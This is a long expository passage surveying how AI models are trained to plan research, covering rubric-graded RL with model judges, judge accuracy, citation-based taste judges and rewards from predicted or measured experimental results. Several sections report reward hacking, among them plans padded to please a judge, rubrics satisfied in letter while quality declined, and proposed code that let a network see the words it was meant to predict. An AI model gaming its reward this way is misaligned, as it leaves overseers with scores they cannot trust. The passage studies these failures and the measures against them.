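For each paper, one language model identified up to three insights that the research depended on. For each insight, it described the goal and constraints the researchers faced, wrote 15 possible criteria, and summarised a reference solution. A second model chose the best of these sets and reduced its criteria to ten. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers at two large conferences, as well as separate collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects.

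One goal was to design a system that improves the documentation language models read before they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeated requirements in the goal, such as full automation, while others covered things the goal did not mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

The judge was Qwen3-30B, a frozen copy of the model from before training. It could see the criteria and the reference solution, so it had an easier job than the model writing the plan. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which included being specific, justifying choices and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of criteria met. Longer plans tend to meet more criteria, and judge models tend to favour length, so a plan of more than 750 words lost a full point.

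Goel and colleagues first trained a smaller model to copy the reference solutions. This reduced the share of criteria it met from 12.0% to 3.4%, although the reference solutions met 24.1%. The model picked up their style, even their first word, but began to miss explicit requirements. RL with rubrics raised the share to 29.7%.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the larger model before and after RL. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

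| What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a scale of 1 to 10. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model 31 times and the original twice. The experts judged 84% of the criteria to be necessary for a good plan. Since they played no part in the training, this is strong evidence that a model can use automatic rubrics to learn something experts value. But the plans also became harder to carry out and unnecessarily complicated.

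For the other fields, Goel and colleagues used a panel of three leading models as judges. They report relative gains of 10 to 15% in one part of the paper and 12 to 22% in another. The panel's preferences matched the experts' only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

The model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, and it did better on the preprints than the model trained on preprints. It is unlikely to have learned machine learning from medical papers. Goel and colleagues conclude that their models learned what people generally want from a research plan, and suggest that RL may mostly have drawn out abilities the models already had. Those abilities are useful, but the sparse-attention team could know that a plan needs a fair comparison and still not know which pattern to compare.

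### Better rubrics and finer feedback

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as training goes on. Once every attempt meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates good attempts from bad ones, and a rubric can't penalise a trick its writer did not foresee. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) addressed these problems by changing the rubrics while training a model that searches the web and the scientific literature and writes long answers with citations.

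At each step, a second model compares a group of attempts and writes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the current rubric leaves out. Others penalise faults such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The training system removes any criterion on which all the attempts get the same score and keeps those on which scores differ most.

This added up to 2 points to average test scores compared with rubrics fixed at the start, and the gap widened as training continued. The final model, with 8 billion weights, averaged 65.6 on four tests of long answers, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's commercial Deep Research system. The judge did not have to be especially capable. 1,000 steps of RL raised the average from 53.9 to 59.6 with GPT-4.1 models writing the criteria and judging the answers. The average still reached 58.3 when Shao and colleagues used their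 starting model for both tasks.

Rubrics can also help with credit assignment. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, divided each attempt into planning, research, review of the evidence, and answering. The judge scores each stage by its own criteria. A stage then gets its own score plus a share of the scores of later stages:

G_k = R_k + Σ λ_kj·R_j, summed over the later stages j

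Here R_k is the judge's score for stage k, and λ_kj is the share of stage j's score that stage k receives. Suppose two attempts end in answers that each score 0.6, but the judge gives one plan 0.8 and the other 0.4. If planning receives half of the answer's score and nothing from the middle stages, the first plan gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the second gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Rewarding only the answer would give both plans the same reward.

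Li and colleagues compared this method with DR Tulu's, using the same starting model, search tools and number of training steps (600). Scoring by stage gave better results on average. Their theoretical analysis shows that it helps when the extra information outweighs the judge's extra errors. This condition is harder to meet for research plans than for written answers, because a judge can check an answer against its sources but must partly predict how a plan will turn out.

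Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that when the same part of a paper supplies both the question and the rubric, some criteria merely repeat the question, which they call criterion leakage. It affected 11.9% to 34.1% of criteria in five earlier data sets, including 31.3% in the machine-learning set of Goel and colleagues. With ten equally weighted criteria, a model could earn about 0.3 of the reward by paraphrasing the question.

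Wang and colleagues therefore wrote each question from the paper's goal and background, and based the reference answer on its methods and experimental design. Leakage fell to 3.7%. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new data, including a stage in which it learned from a copy of itself that could see the rubric. After training, its average score on five tests rose from 33.7 to 38.6. These results depend heavily on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the criteria, measured the leakage and scored the answers.

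Some leakage may even be desirable. A criterion that repeats "the system must be automatic" checks whether a plan follows its instructions, and the experts in the co-scientist study noticed that the untrained model's plans sometimes didn't follow theirs. A criterion that nobody could infer from the question may instead test whether the plan resembles the paper's method. For example, if the paper's network learned which comparisons to keep, the rubric might penalise a good plan that used a fixed pattern. Rewards for similarity to researchers' recorded decisions have the same drawback.

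### How good are the judges?

All of these methods require a judge that can tell better work from worse. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals for 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who read it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

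From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The test is whether a model also prefers the higher-scored proposal.

When the researchers judged proposals for the same question, their preferences before discussion matched only 53% of the time. Discussion and requiring strong confidence raised this to 68%. For the final pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77%. A stricter method, which uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

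Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct. More came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. The 77% is the rate of agreement on relatively clear cases, and more careful reading would therefore not bring it to 100%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both are among the strongest models at other work. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals for the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

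With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. The standard error of a score of 60% is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The human estimate rests on 85 pairs and has an interval of about 68% to 86%. The gap between people and the best model is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. The true uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear ten times.

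Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 60% about two times in five. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it did more than guess. Longer reasoning also raised its score from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) found similarly mixed results in machine learning. Eight models compared 80 pairs of possible next steps for recent papers and preferred the authors' own choice between 45.0% and 67.5% of the time. The authors may have been wrong, so a model that disagreed with them did not necessarily have poor taste.

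AI judges have done better with finished papers. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and rates them with an automated reviewer. Lu, Lu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that the automated reviewer predicted conferences' decisions on papers about as well as human reviewers did. Human reviewers often disagree, so this is a modest standard. A finished paper also contains results, which a plan lacks.

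The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a large AI conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conferences. The result shows that the system could produce one paper of workshop standard, but it does not test whether the automated reviewer would be a good source of reward.

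### Errors that averaging does not remove

A company could ask for a hundred judgements of each plan and average them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

As with repeated experiments, averaging a judge's scores removes the noise but not the bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Suppose one plan deserves 0.6 and another 0.5, but the judge adds 0.2 to the second because it is padded. The padded plan will win by about 0.7 to 0.6 however many times the judge scores them.

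Using several different judges helps only so far as they make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of N judges is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Averaging the scores of ten judges reduces the typical error by 68% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges reduce it by only 26%, and a million would reduce it by 29%.

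AI models' opinions of research ideas seem to be correlated. *TIGER* (2026) trained reward models, which predict a rater's preferences, on the choices of three AI raters and two human raters with PhD-level expertise. A reward model trained on one AI rater's choices predicted another AI rater's choices 76 to 91% of the time, but the human raters' choices only 46 to 67% of the time. A reward model trained on one person's choices predicted the other person's about 75% of the time. Two people can't represent all researchers, but the result suggests that a panel of AI judges may provide far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

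### Training against a judge

A model can learn to exploit a judge's bias, just as it can exploit a faulty test. If padding a plan adds 0.2 to its reward and real improvements are hard to find, the model will learn to pad. It can do this without representing the judge or planning to deceive it.

Goel and colleagues observed something like this. For about 120 training steps, their judge's scores rose together with those of a stronger outside grader, Claude 4 Sonnet. After that, only the judge's scores kept rising. Later plans contained unnecessary details, which may have inflated the judge's scores. The judge also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while the outside grader rated them as less and less so. They used the model from step 100, before the scores diverged, for their main results, but the experts still found its plans less feasible than the untrained model's.

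Several groups measured such divergence in 2026. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with the training judge and with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed. Both scores used the same rubrics and weights, so any gap between them came from the judges. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the study found that models learned to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers declined. A better judge alone can't fix this if the rubric omits something important.

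A gap between the two judges' scores could also arise because one judge is stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore recommends tracking both scores during training, and does so every 20 steps on questions unlike those used for training. A judge that is always 0.1 too generous raises its whole curve by 0.1 but doesn't change the curve's direction, so one score rising while the other falls is good evidence of reward hacking.

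The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If both judges score padded text higher, both curves will rise as the model adds padding. The correlated preferences in *TIGER* suggest that this could easily happen with research ideas. Only human experts or the results of experiments would then expose the problem, and the experts may also favor padding.

Developers have several ways to limit reward hacking. They can stop training when an outside grader's scores level off, as Goel and colleagues did, or add criteria that penalize new tricks, as in *DR Tulu*. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so the model does not keep training against the same rubric. RubricArmor tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. These methods make particular weaknesses harder to exploit, but none enables a judge to predict how an experiment will turn out.

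### Good plans and good results

Human experts lack that knowledge too. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea for research on language models to carry out. Experts had written some of the ideas and a language model the others. In an earlier study, experts who read only the ideas had rated the model's as more novel than the human ones.

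Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas were rated higher in the end on many of these measures. The final ratings were still opinions, and 43 projects are too few to measure the difference precisely, but these reviewers could see the results of trying each idea. A judge that perfectly imitated the first group of reviewers would have rewarded many ideas that the second group rated lower.

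*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a possible reason. In a blinded comparison, experts found that AI-written proposals came closest to real papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Presentation is easy to reward because a judge can see it in the proposal, but success depends on things the proposal may not contain, such as whether a network with fewer comparisons can still connect page 3 of a document with page 90.

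The same uncertainty applies to the co-scientist study. Its experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better research outcomes 73.4% of the time, but nobody carried out the plans. Their opinion is most convincing where a plan's faults are visible in advance. A rubric can teach a model to include a test on distant pages, because its absence is easy to see in the plan. A rubric helps much less in choosing between two complete, sensible plans when the better one depends on what the experiments will show.

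## Rewards from citations and known results

Researchers have already tried thousands of sensible plans and published the results. A company can hide a plan's result from its model, ask the model to predict it, and reward correct predictions. AI 2027 suggested tasks of this kind. They need no new experiments, and a program can grade them instantly.

Citation counts are one of the few ways to score the choice of a research problem, because they show which papers other researchers went on to use. Experimental results that show which of two methods worked better are more relevant to choosing the next experiment.

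### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They started with 2.1 million papers that had appeared on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024. Raw counts depend heavily on a paper's age and field, so they paired papers from the same narrow subject category and similar dates. If c₁ is the higher citation count and c₂ the lower, they kept a pair only when

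c₁ − c₂ ≥ 8 and (c₁ − c₂) / c₁ ≥ 0.3

A pair of papers with 20 and 10 citations qualifies, but a pair with 120 and 100 does not, because the gap is only 17% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% from physics and 10% from computer science.

The judge model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each pair. One pass through the data takes about 5.8 million attempts, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

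For the main test, Tong and colleagues used 1,000 pairs with wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. The larger of their two main models, with 30 billion weights, improved on every test:

| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
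| Papers like those in the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Conference submissions, compared by reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |

The judge did as well on papers from the following year as on those from the training period. It improved less in fields it wasn't trained on. Training on computer science alone raised its physics score by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points when the training included physics. Some of what it learned seems to apply to research in general, but much of it was specific to a field.

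GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without citation training. The trained judge scored about one point higher, a difference too small to mean much on 1,000 pairs. The training may mostly have taught a small model what larger models already learn from pretraining.

### From the judge to an idea generator

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge, with 4 billion weights, to train models that propose ideas. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025, a model read the title and abstract and wrote eight proposals for a follow-up paper, each consisting of a title and abstract. The judge compared every pair of proposals, making 28 comparisons per paper. A proposal's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won, so five wins earned 0.71.

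Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training. By majority vote, they preferred the larger trained generator's idea 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time for follow-ups to papers from after the training period.

No human expert rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The three models also judged them on the same question used to produce the reward, which was which of two abstracts would collect more citations. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator with an ordinary judge that had not learned from citations, the generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the comparisons on the two sets. Since 50% would mean no improvement, most of the gain came from training against an AI judge, and the citation data added 8.5 and 12.5 points.

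Tong and colleagues defend the panel by pointing out that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But abstracts of real papers often report experimental results, so this accuracy may not carry over to generated abstracts, which can make claims no one has tested. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that without experiments the ratings may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and they suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

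### A careful paper loses its pair

Suppose two papers on sparse attention appear in the same month and category. The first retests six published attention patterns with equal training time and finds that four fail on questions that require combining information from distant pages. The second introduces a new pattern with a memorable name and a high score on a popular benchmark. Two years later, the first has 12 citations and the second has 60. The gap of 48 is 80% of the higher count, so the pair easily qualifies for training.

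The judge compares the two papers eight times. Six times it chooses the second paper because that paper offers a method others can use, and twice it chooses the first because its comparisons are fair. The average reward is 0.75, so GRPO gives each of the six attempts an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two −1.73. Training makes the judge less likely to count fair comparisons in a paper's favour.

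One pair out of 720,341 hardly matters, and if careful retests won as often as they lost, the effects would cancel. If they usually lose, the judge will learn, correctly, that retests attract fewer citations. This becomes harmful when the judge's prediction is used as a reward. Suppose one of the generator's eight proposals is to check whether a popular pattern really works, and it wins only one of its seven comparisons. It earns a reward of 0.14, and the generator learns to propose new patterns instead. Measuring the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because its citation predictions would be correct.

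Critics of citation counts think such biases are common. *Metrics Over Merit* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that citation metrics favour popular topics over new ideas. *MIRAI* (2026) repeats older complaints that citation counts can be manipulated and that they disadvantage recent papers and early-career researchers. Researchers are also more likely to notice, and so to cite, work by people they have heard of, which can make those people better known still. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, therefore adjusts citation counts for how widely an author's earlier work had been cited.

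*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) calculates how far such distortions would mislead someone who picks the most cited papers. Let T be a paper's true value and C its citation score, both measured from the average, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If both follow bell curves, then the expected value of a paper with citation score c is

E[T | C = c] = ρ² × c

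With a correlation of 0.5, papers with citation scores 100 points above the mean average only 25 points above it in value. The other 75 points come from whatever else attracts citations. Real citation counts do not follow a bell curve, but the same caution applies to the idea generator, because RL trains it to produce whatever the judge rates highest.

### What the controls rule out

Tong and colleagues hid authors' names from the judge and matched papers by category and date to remove the most obvious differences between them. They also tested the judge on 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers, and on 245 pairs with closely related topics. Training raised the two main models' scores by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, so famous authors and popular subjects can't explain all of the improvement.

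These controls applied only to the tests. The training pairs were not matched by author, and controlling for topic would not have helped the careful paper in the example, because both papers are about sparse attention. The success on reviewers' scores is encouraging, since reviewers rate a submission before it has had much time to collect citations. However, that test compared the best-rated tenth of submissions with the worst-rated tenth, so a judge could pass it and still be poor at choosing between two good papers.

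Citation delay is the hardest bias to remove. Tong and colleagues counted the citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when none was more than 19 months old. They concede that some papers get few citations at first and become highly influential later, and they suggest modelling how citations build up over time. But a company can't include a paper's late success in its training data until it happens. In the years when most researchers neglected neural networks, good papers about them would often have been the less-cited paper in their pairs.

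Other records of approval have similar weaknesses. *MIRAI* uses PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers, and reports that such measures identify milestone papers better than plain citation counts. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) instead trains models on which journals published the work and how prestigious those journals are. This replaces the preferences of later readers with those of editors and reviewers, who also follow fashions.

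### Predicting which method worked

Experimental results depend less on popularity than citations do. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods from the same paper. Each pair had been tested on at least three benchmarks, and the models were asked which method had done better on most of them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search earlier papers. It then predicted 77% of 1,585 new pairs correctly, compared with about 52% without fine-tuning.

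They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to predict 45 of the pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each.

| Who predicted the 45 results | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 64.4% |

The system got 29 pairs right, the majority votes 22, and the best experts 27. Choosing the best experts after seeing their scores inflates their result, but a lead of two pairs would be weak evidence in any case. The 95% confidence interval for the system's score runs from about 50% to 78%. The results show more clearly that experts in a field do badly at this task, at least in nine minutes, so a reward from actual results could teach a model something that experts' opinions could not.

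*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, partly with RL. It used 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards, which list the scores of different methods on the same benchmark. In the RL version, the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing and gained 3 points for a correct choice or lost 3 for a wrong one, with small adjustments for format. The scoring again required a correct answer with the ideas presented in both orders.

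| Model | Leaderboard pairs | Other fields, 2024 onwards | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained but reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give only the answer | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained with RL to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

Plain fine-tuning worked better on pairs like those in the training data, and RL worked slightly better elsewhere. Both versions were much less accurate in other fields, where they did about as well as GPT-5.

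The RL model's explanations were weaker than its answers. They got shorter during training, and the model often justified a choice with a superficial claim, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. In another run the model stopped reasoning. When Mule and colleagues penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer. The reward covered only the choice and the format, so training did not reward good arguments. A third version kept its explanations coherent and scored equally well on the leaderboard pairs.

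### Leaked answers and hindsight

A model might predict a past result correctly because the paper was in its pretraining data. This makes its judgement look better in a test than it is. The problem is worse in training, because the model is rewarded for recall and gets little practice at judgement.

Wen and colleagues guarded against this by requiring at least one method in each test pair to date from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. They also restricted the model's searches to papers from before that date. Tong and colleagues similarly tested their models on papers that appeared after the base models were released, so the base models can't have been trained on them. Citation training still raised accuracy on these papers by 11.9 points. Mule and colleagues' main test did not separate old papers from new ones, but the untrained model scored poorly, which suggests that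 it could not simply recall the answers.

The descriptions can also contain clues to the result. Someone who knows that learned comparisons beat a fixed pattern will tend to describe the fixed pattern as "rigid". Wen and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions from the papers and told it to leave out results, and students checked the test examples. Mule and colleagues also checked their test set by hand and removed remarks about performance. Such checks are more likely to catch a sentence that gives away the winner than a slant in the wording.

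Papers usually report success for the method they introduce, so a model could also do well by simply picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it either. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as choosing the more specialised idea. Over the 289 they could test, accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one. The system therefore relied on such features to some extent, but was often right without them.

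The strongest test of the system used unpublished results. Researchers had implemented 35 new ideas, about half of them written by an AI. The system predicted whether each idea beat an existing method, and was right for 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). That is encouraging, but with so few pairs the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 80%. If most of the new ideas had failed, always betting on the existing method would also have scored well above 50%.

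### The missing failures

Because papers leave out most failed attempts, a model trained on published results may conclude that new methods generally help.

Failures are very common. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked an untrained model for ways to improve small language models and then ran the experiments. 70.4% of its proposals for ordinary models, which write one token after another, made the results worse.

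Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, avoided both leaked answers and missing failures by running new experiments. They had three models propose changes to programs for eight old Kaggle competitions, with instructions that half the changes should make the score worse. They then gave five models each program, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. After removing failed runs and unusable predictions, they had 269 results.

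Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning the actual results accounted for about half the variation in its predictions. GPT-6 Astra reached 76% and 0.38. Under simple assumptions, choosing the idea a model ranks highest yields √R² of the gain from the best idea, or about 70% for Opus 5.5. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

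All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Underestimating matters little for training with GRPO, because shrinking every prediction by the same proportion leaves the advantages unchanged. Ranking ideas in the wrong order does more harm. The competitions were old and public, so the models had probably read about what tends to work in them, even though these results were new.

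A predictor would be more useful if it could indicate which of its predictions were reliable. *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, found that human experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to predict and 80% of the time on those they considered feasible. Current models could not separate the questions they were likely to get right from those they were likely to get wrong. A company that could tell which predictions to trust could use those as rewards and run experiments for the rest.

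### From predicting experiments to proposing them

Someone who can pick the better of two attention patterns may never think of a new one. Wen et al. and Mule et al. suggest using their predictors as reward models for systems that generate ideas, but neither group tested this.

Lin and colleagues tested a reward based mostly on predicted results. One language model proposed changes to the design or training of small language models, and a second predicted how much each change would help. The reward also included a bonus for unusual proposals and penalties for repeated or unworkable ones. The researchers estimate that running 25,600 proposals, rather than predicting their results, would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours.

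The predictor could consult the records of 100 real experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that such records can improve a model's ranking of experiments more than switching to a different model or allowing more reasoning. The records have an advantage over published papers because they include failures as well as successes.

Lin and colleagues then ran the trained generator's proposals on tasks it had not seen. For ordinary language models, the average proposal reduced prediction error by 0.017 bits per byte of text, whereas before training it had increased the error by 0.008. The share of harmful proposals fell from 70.4% to 39.2%. GPT-6-sol, a much stronger model, reduced the error by 0.006 when it could consult the records of 300 experiments. This is good evidence that predicted results can teach a model to propose better experiments, at least when the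 goal is fixed and one training run is enough to show whether a proposal worked. It provides little evidence about choosing the goal.

With a fixed set of records, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random. As the generator improved, its proposals became less like those in the records, and RL favoured the ones whose benefits the predictor overestimated. Lin and colleagues kept the predictions useful by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the records.

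## Rewards from experiments run during training

Lin and colleagues predicted most of their results because running every experiment would have cost too much. A company with enough chips could run them all and use the measured results as rewards. A model could then no longer earn rewards from a predictor's mistakes, because its ideas would have to work when tried. But people would still have to decide what to measure, and reward hacking would still be possible.

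### From a goal to a score

The sparse-attention team wants a model that reads long documents well using little compute. The team has to replace that goal with a narrower task so that a program can score progress. It could use the same starting code and training text for every design, train each network for 25 minutes on eight chips, and score it on how well it predicts the text of new reports. A language model proposes a change, a coding agent writes it, the network is trained on the chips, and a program returns the score.

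Without a fixed budget, a design could win just by being trained for longer. The team also has to prevent the model from accessing the scoring code and set aside a second test that isn't used to choose designs. A design that does well on the first test but badly on the second has probably exploited some quirk of the first.

The team can use the scores in two ways. The first is evolutionary search, in which a program shows the model some of the best designs so far, asks for variations and new ideas, runs them, and repeats. The team gets a better attention design, but because the model's weights don't change, the model will be no better at choosing experiments for the next project. The second is RL, which changes the weights and could therefore teach the model research taste, if what it learns applies to other problems.

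A model learns nothing lasting from the search itself, but the search leaves useful records. According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, a model that reads the records of experiments in one setting can apply what it finds to other settings. A company could also train a model on these records later.

### Search and RL on the same problems

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on two problems. One was to train a language model with 124 million weights to predict text as accurately as possible in 25 minutes. The other was to improve GRPO itself so that it taught a small model to solve more mathematics problems in a fixed time. Proposals could range from a new learning rate to a new network design.

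During development, some proposals changed the attention mechanism so that the network had access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues stopped this by revealing one word at a time in the final test.

A language model also wrote the code for each idea. In the searches, the same model proposed the idea and wrote its code. When Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented their own ideas for the text-prediction problem, over 90% of the ideas ran. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 did. The reward therefore depends partly on the model that writes the code, and a good idea scores zero if that model can't implement it.

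The search lasted ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for mathematics and 80 for text prediction.

| Problem | Starting method | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time to reach a set prediction error | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human mathematics result came from a student on a Stanford course that had set the same problem. The search's lead of 0.6 points means little, because it is the best of hundreds of scores on the same questions. Sonnet found the winning method in the second round of the search by removing GRPO's limit on how far one round of training can shift the model, then tuning the settings. The other human result came from a public speed contest, whose best entry was about nine times faster than anything the search found. Opus kept finding better ideas as the search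 went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

For RL, Si and colleagues trained a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO. Each step compared 256 ideas for mathematics, with one GPU per idea, or 128 ideas for text prediction, with eight GPUs per idea. Text prediction therefore needed 1,024 GPUs at once. If every idea had used its full 25 minutes, the 68 training steps for text prediction would have taken about 29,000 GPU-hours for some 8,700 attempts, about one for every 600 that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

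The reward was accuracy for mathematics and 1 divided by the prediction error for text prediction. Ideas that didn't run earned zero. Average rewards rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 on text prediction, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement.

Although the average rewards rose, the average idea after training was still worse than changing nothing. A proposal that matched the starting method would have earned 0.48 on mathematics and about 0.31 on text prediction. The model may have learned mainly to propose changes that didn't crash. If every idea that ran had exactly matched the starting method, a rise from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would have produced the same text-prediction averages.

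Ideas that came after long reasoning were more likely to fail to run, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training, whereas R1-Zero's had grown longer. The ideas also became less varied. Versions of just two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 text-prediction ideas at the start of training and 119 by the end. One change replaced the network's method of rescaling its internal numbers with an older one, and the other averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

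### Why a better average can hide a worse search

Suppose a safe change to the attention code always scores 0.50, while an ambitious one scores 0.70 one time in five and otherwise crashes. The ambitious change averages 0.14, so GRPO makes the model less likely to propose it. But if the team tries eight ambitious changes whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

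1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

A research team can use the best of eight attempts and discard the other seven. Research often depends on the best of many attempts, but standard GRPO trains the model to raise its average reward.

Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies on the mathematics problem. Showing the model results from earlier rounds brought no clear gain. Rewarding longer answers stopped the model's reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. Penalising ideas that shared many words with earlier ones kept the wording varied, and the ideas still improved, but not noticeably faster than without the penalty.

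The study doesn't show that search is better than RL in general, because the searches used much stronger models. It also doesn't show whether RL taught any research taste, because Si and colleagues trained on one problem at a time and did not test the trained models on new ones.

### Different words, same method

In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for lessons that would carry over. They first trained a model to imitate successful changes in the histories of software projects. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on past successes and failures to predict whether a change would help, and used its predictions as the reward for RL.

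On the task used for training, RL raised both the average reward and the best reward out of eight ideas, so it can improve the best idea, at least as scored by a verifier. On unseen tasks, however, the average fell slightly and the best of eight barely changed.

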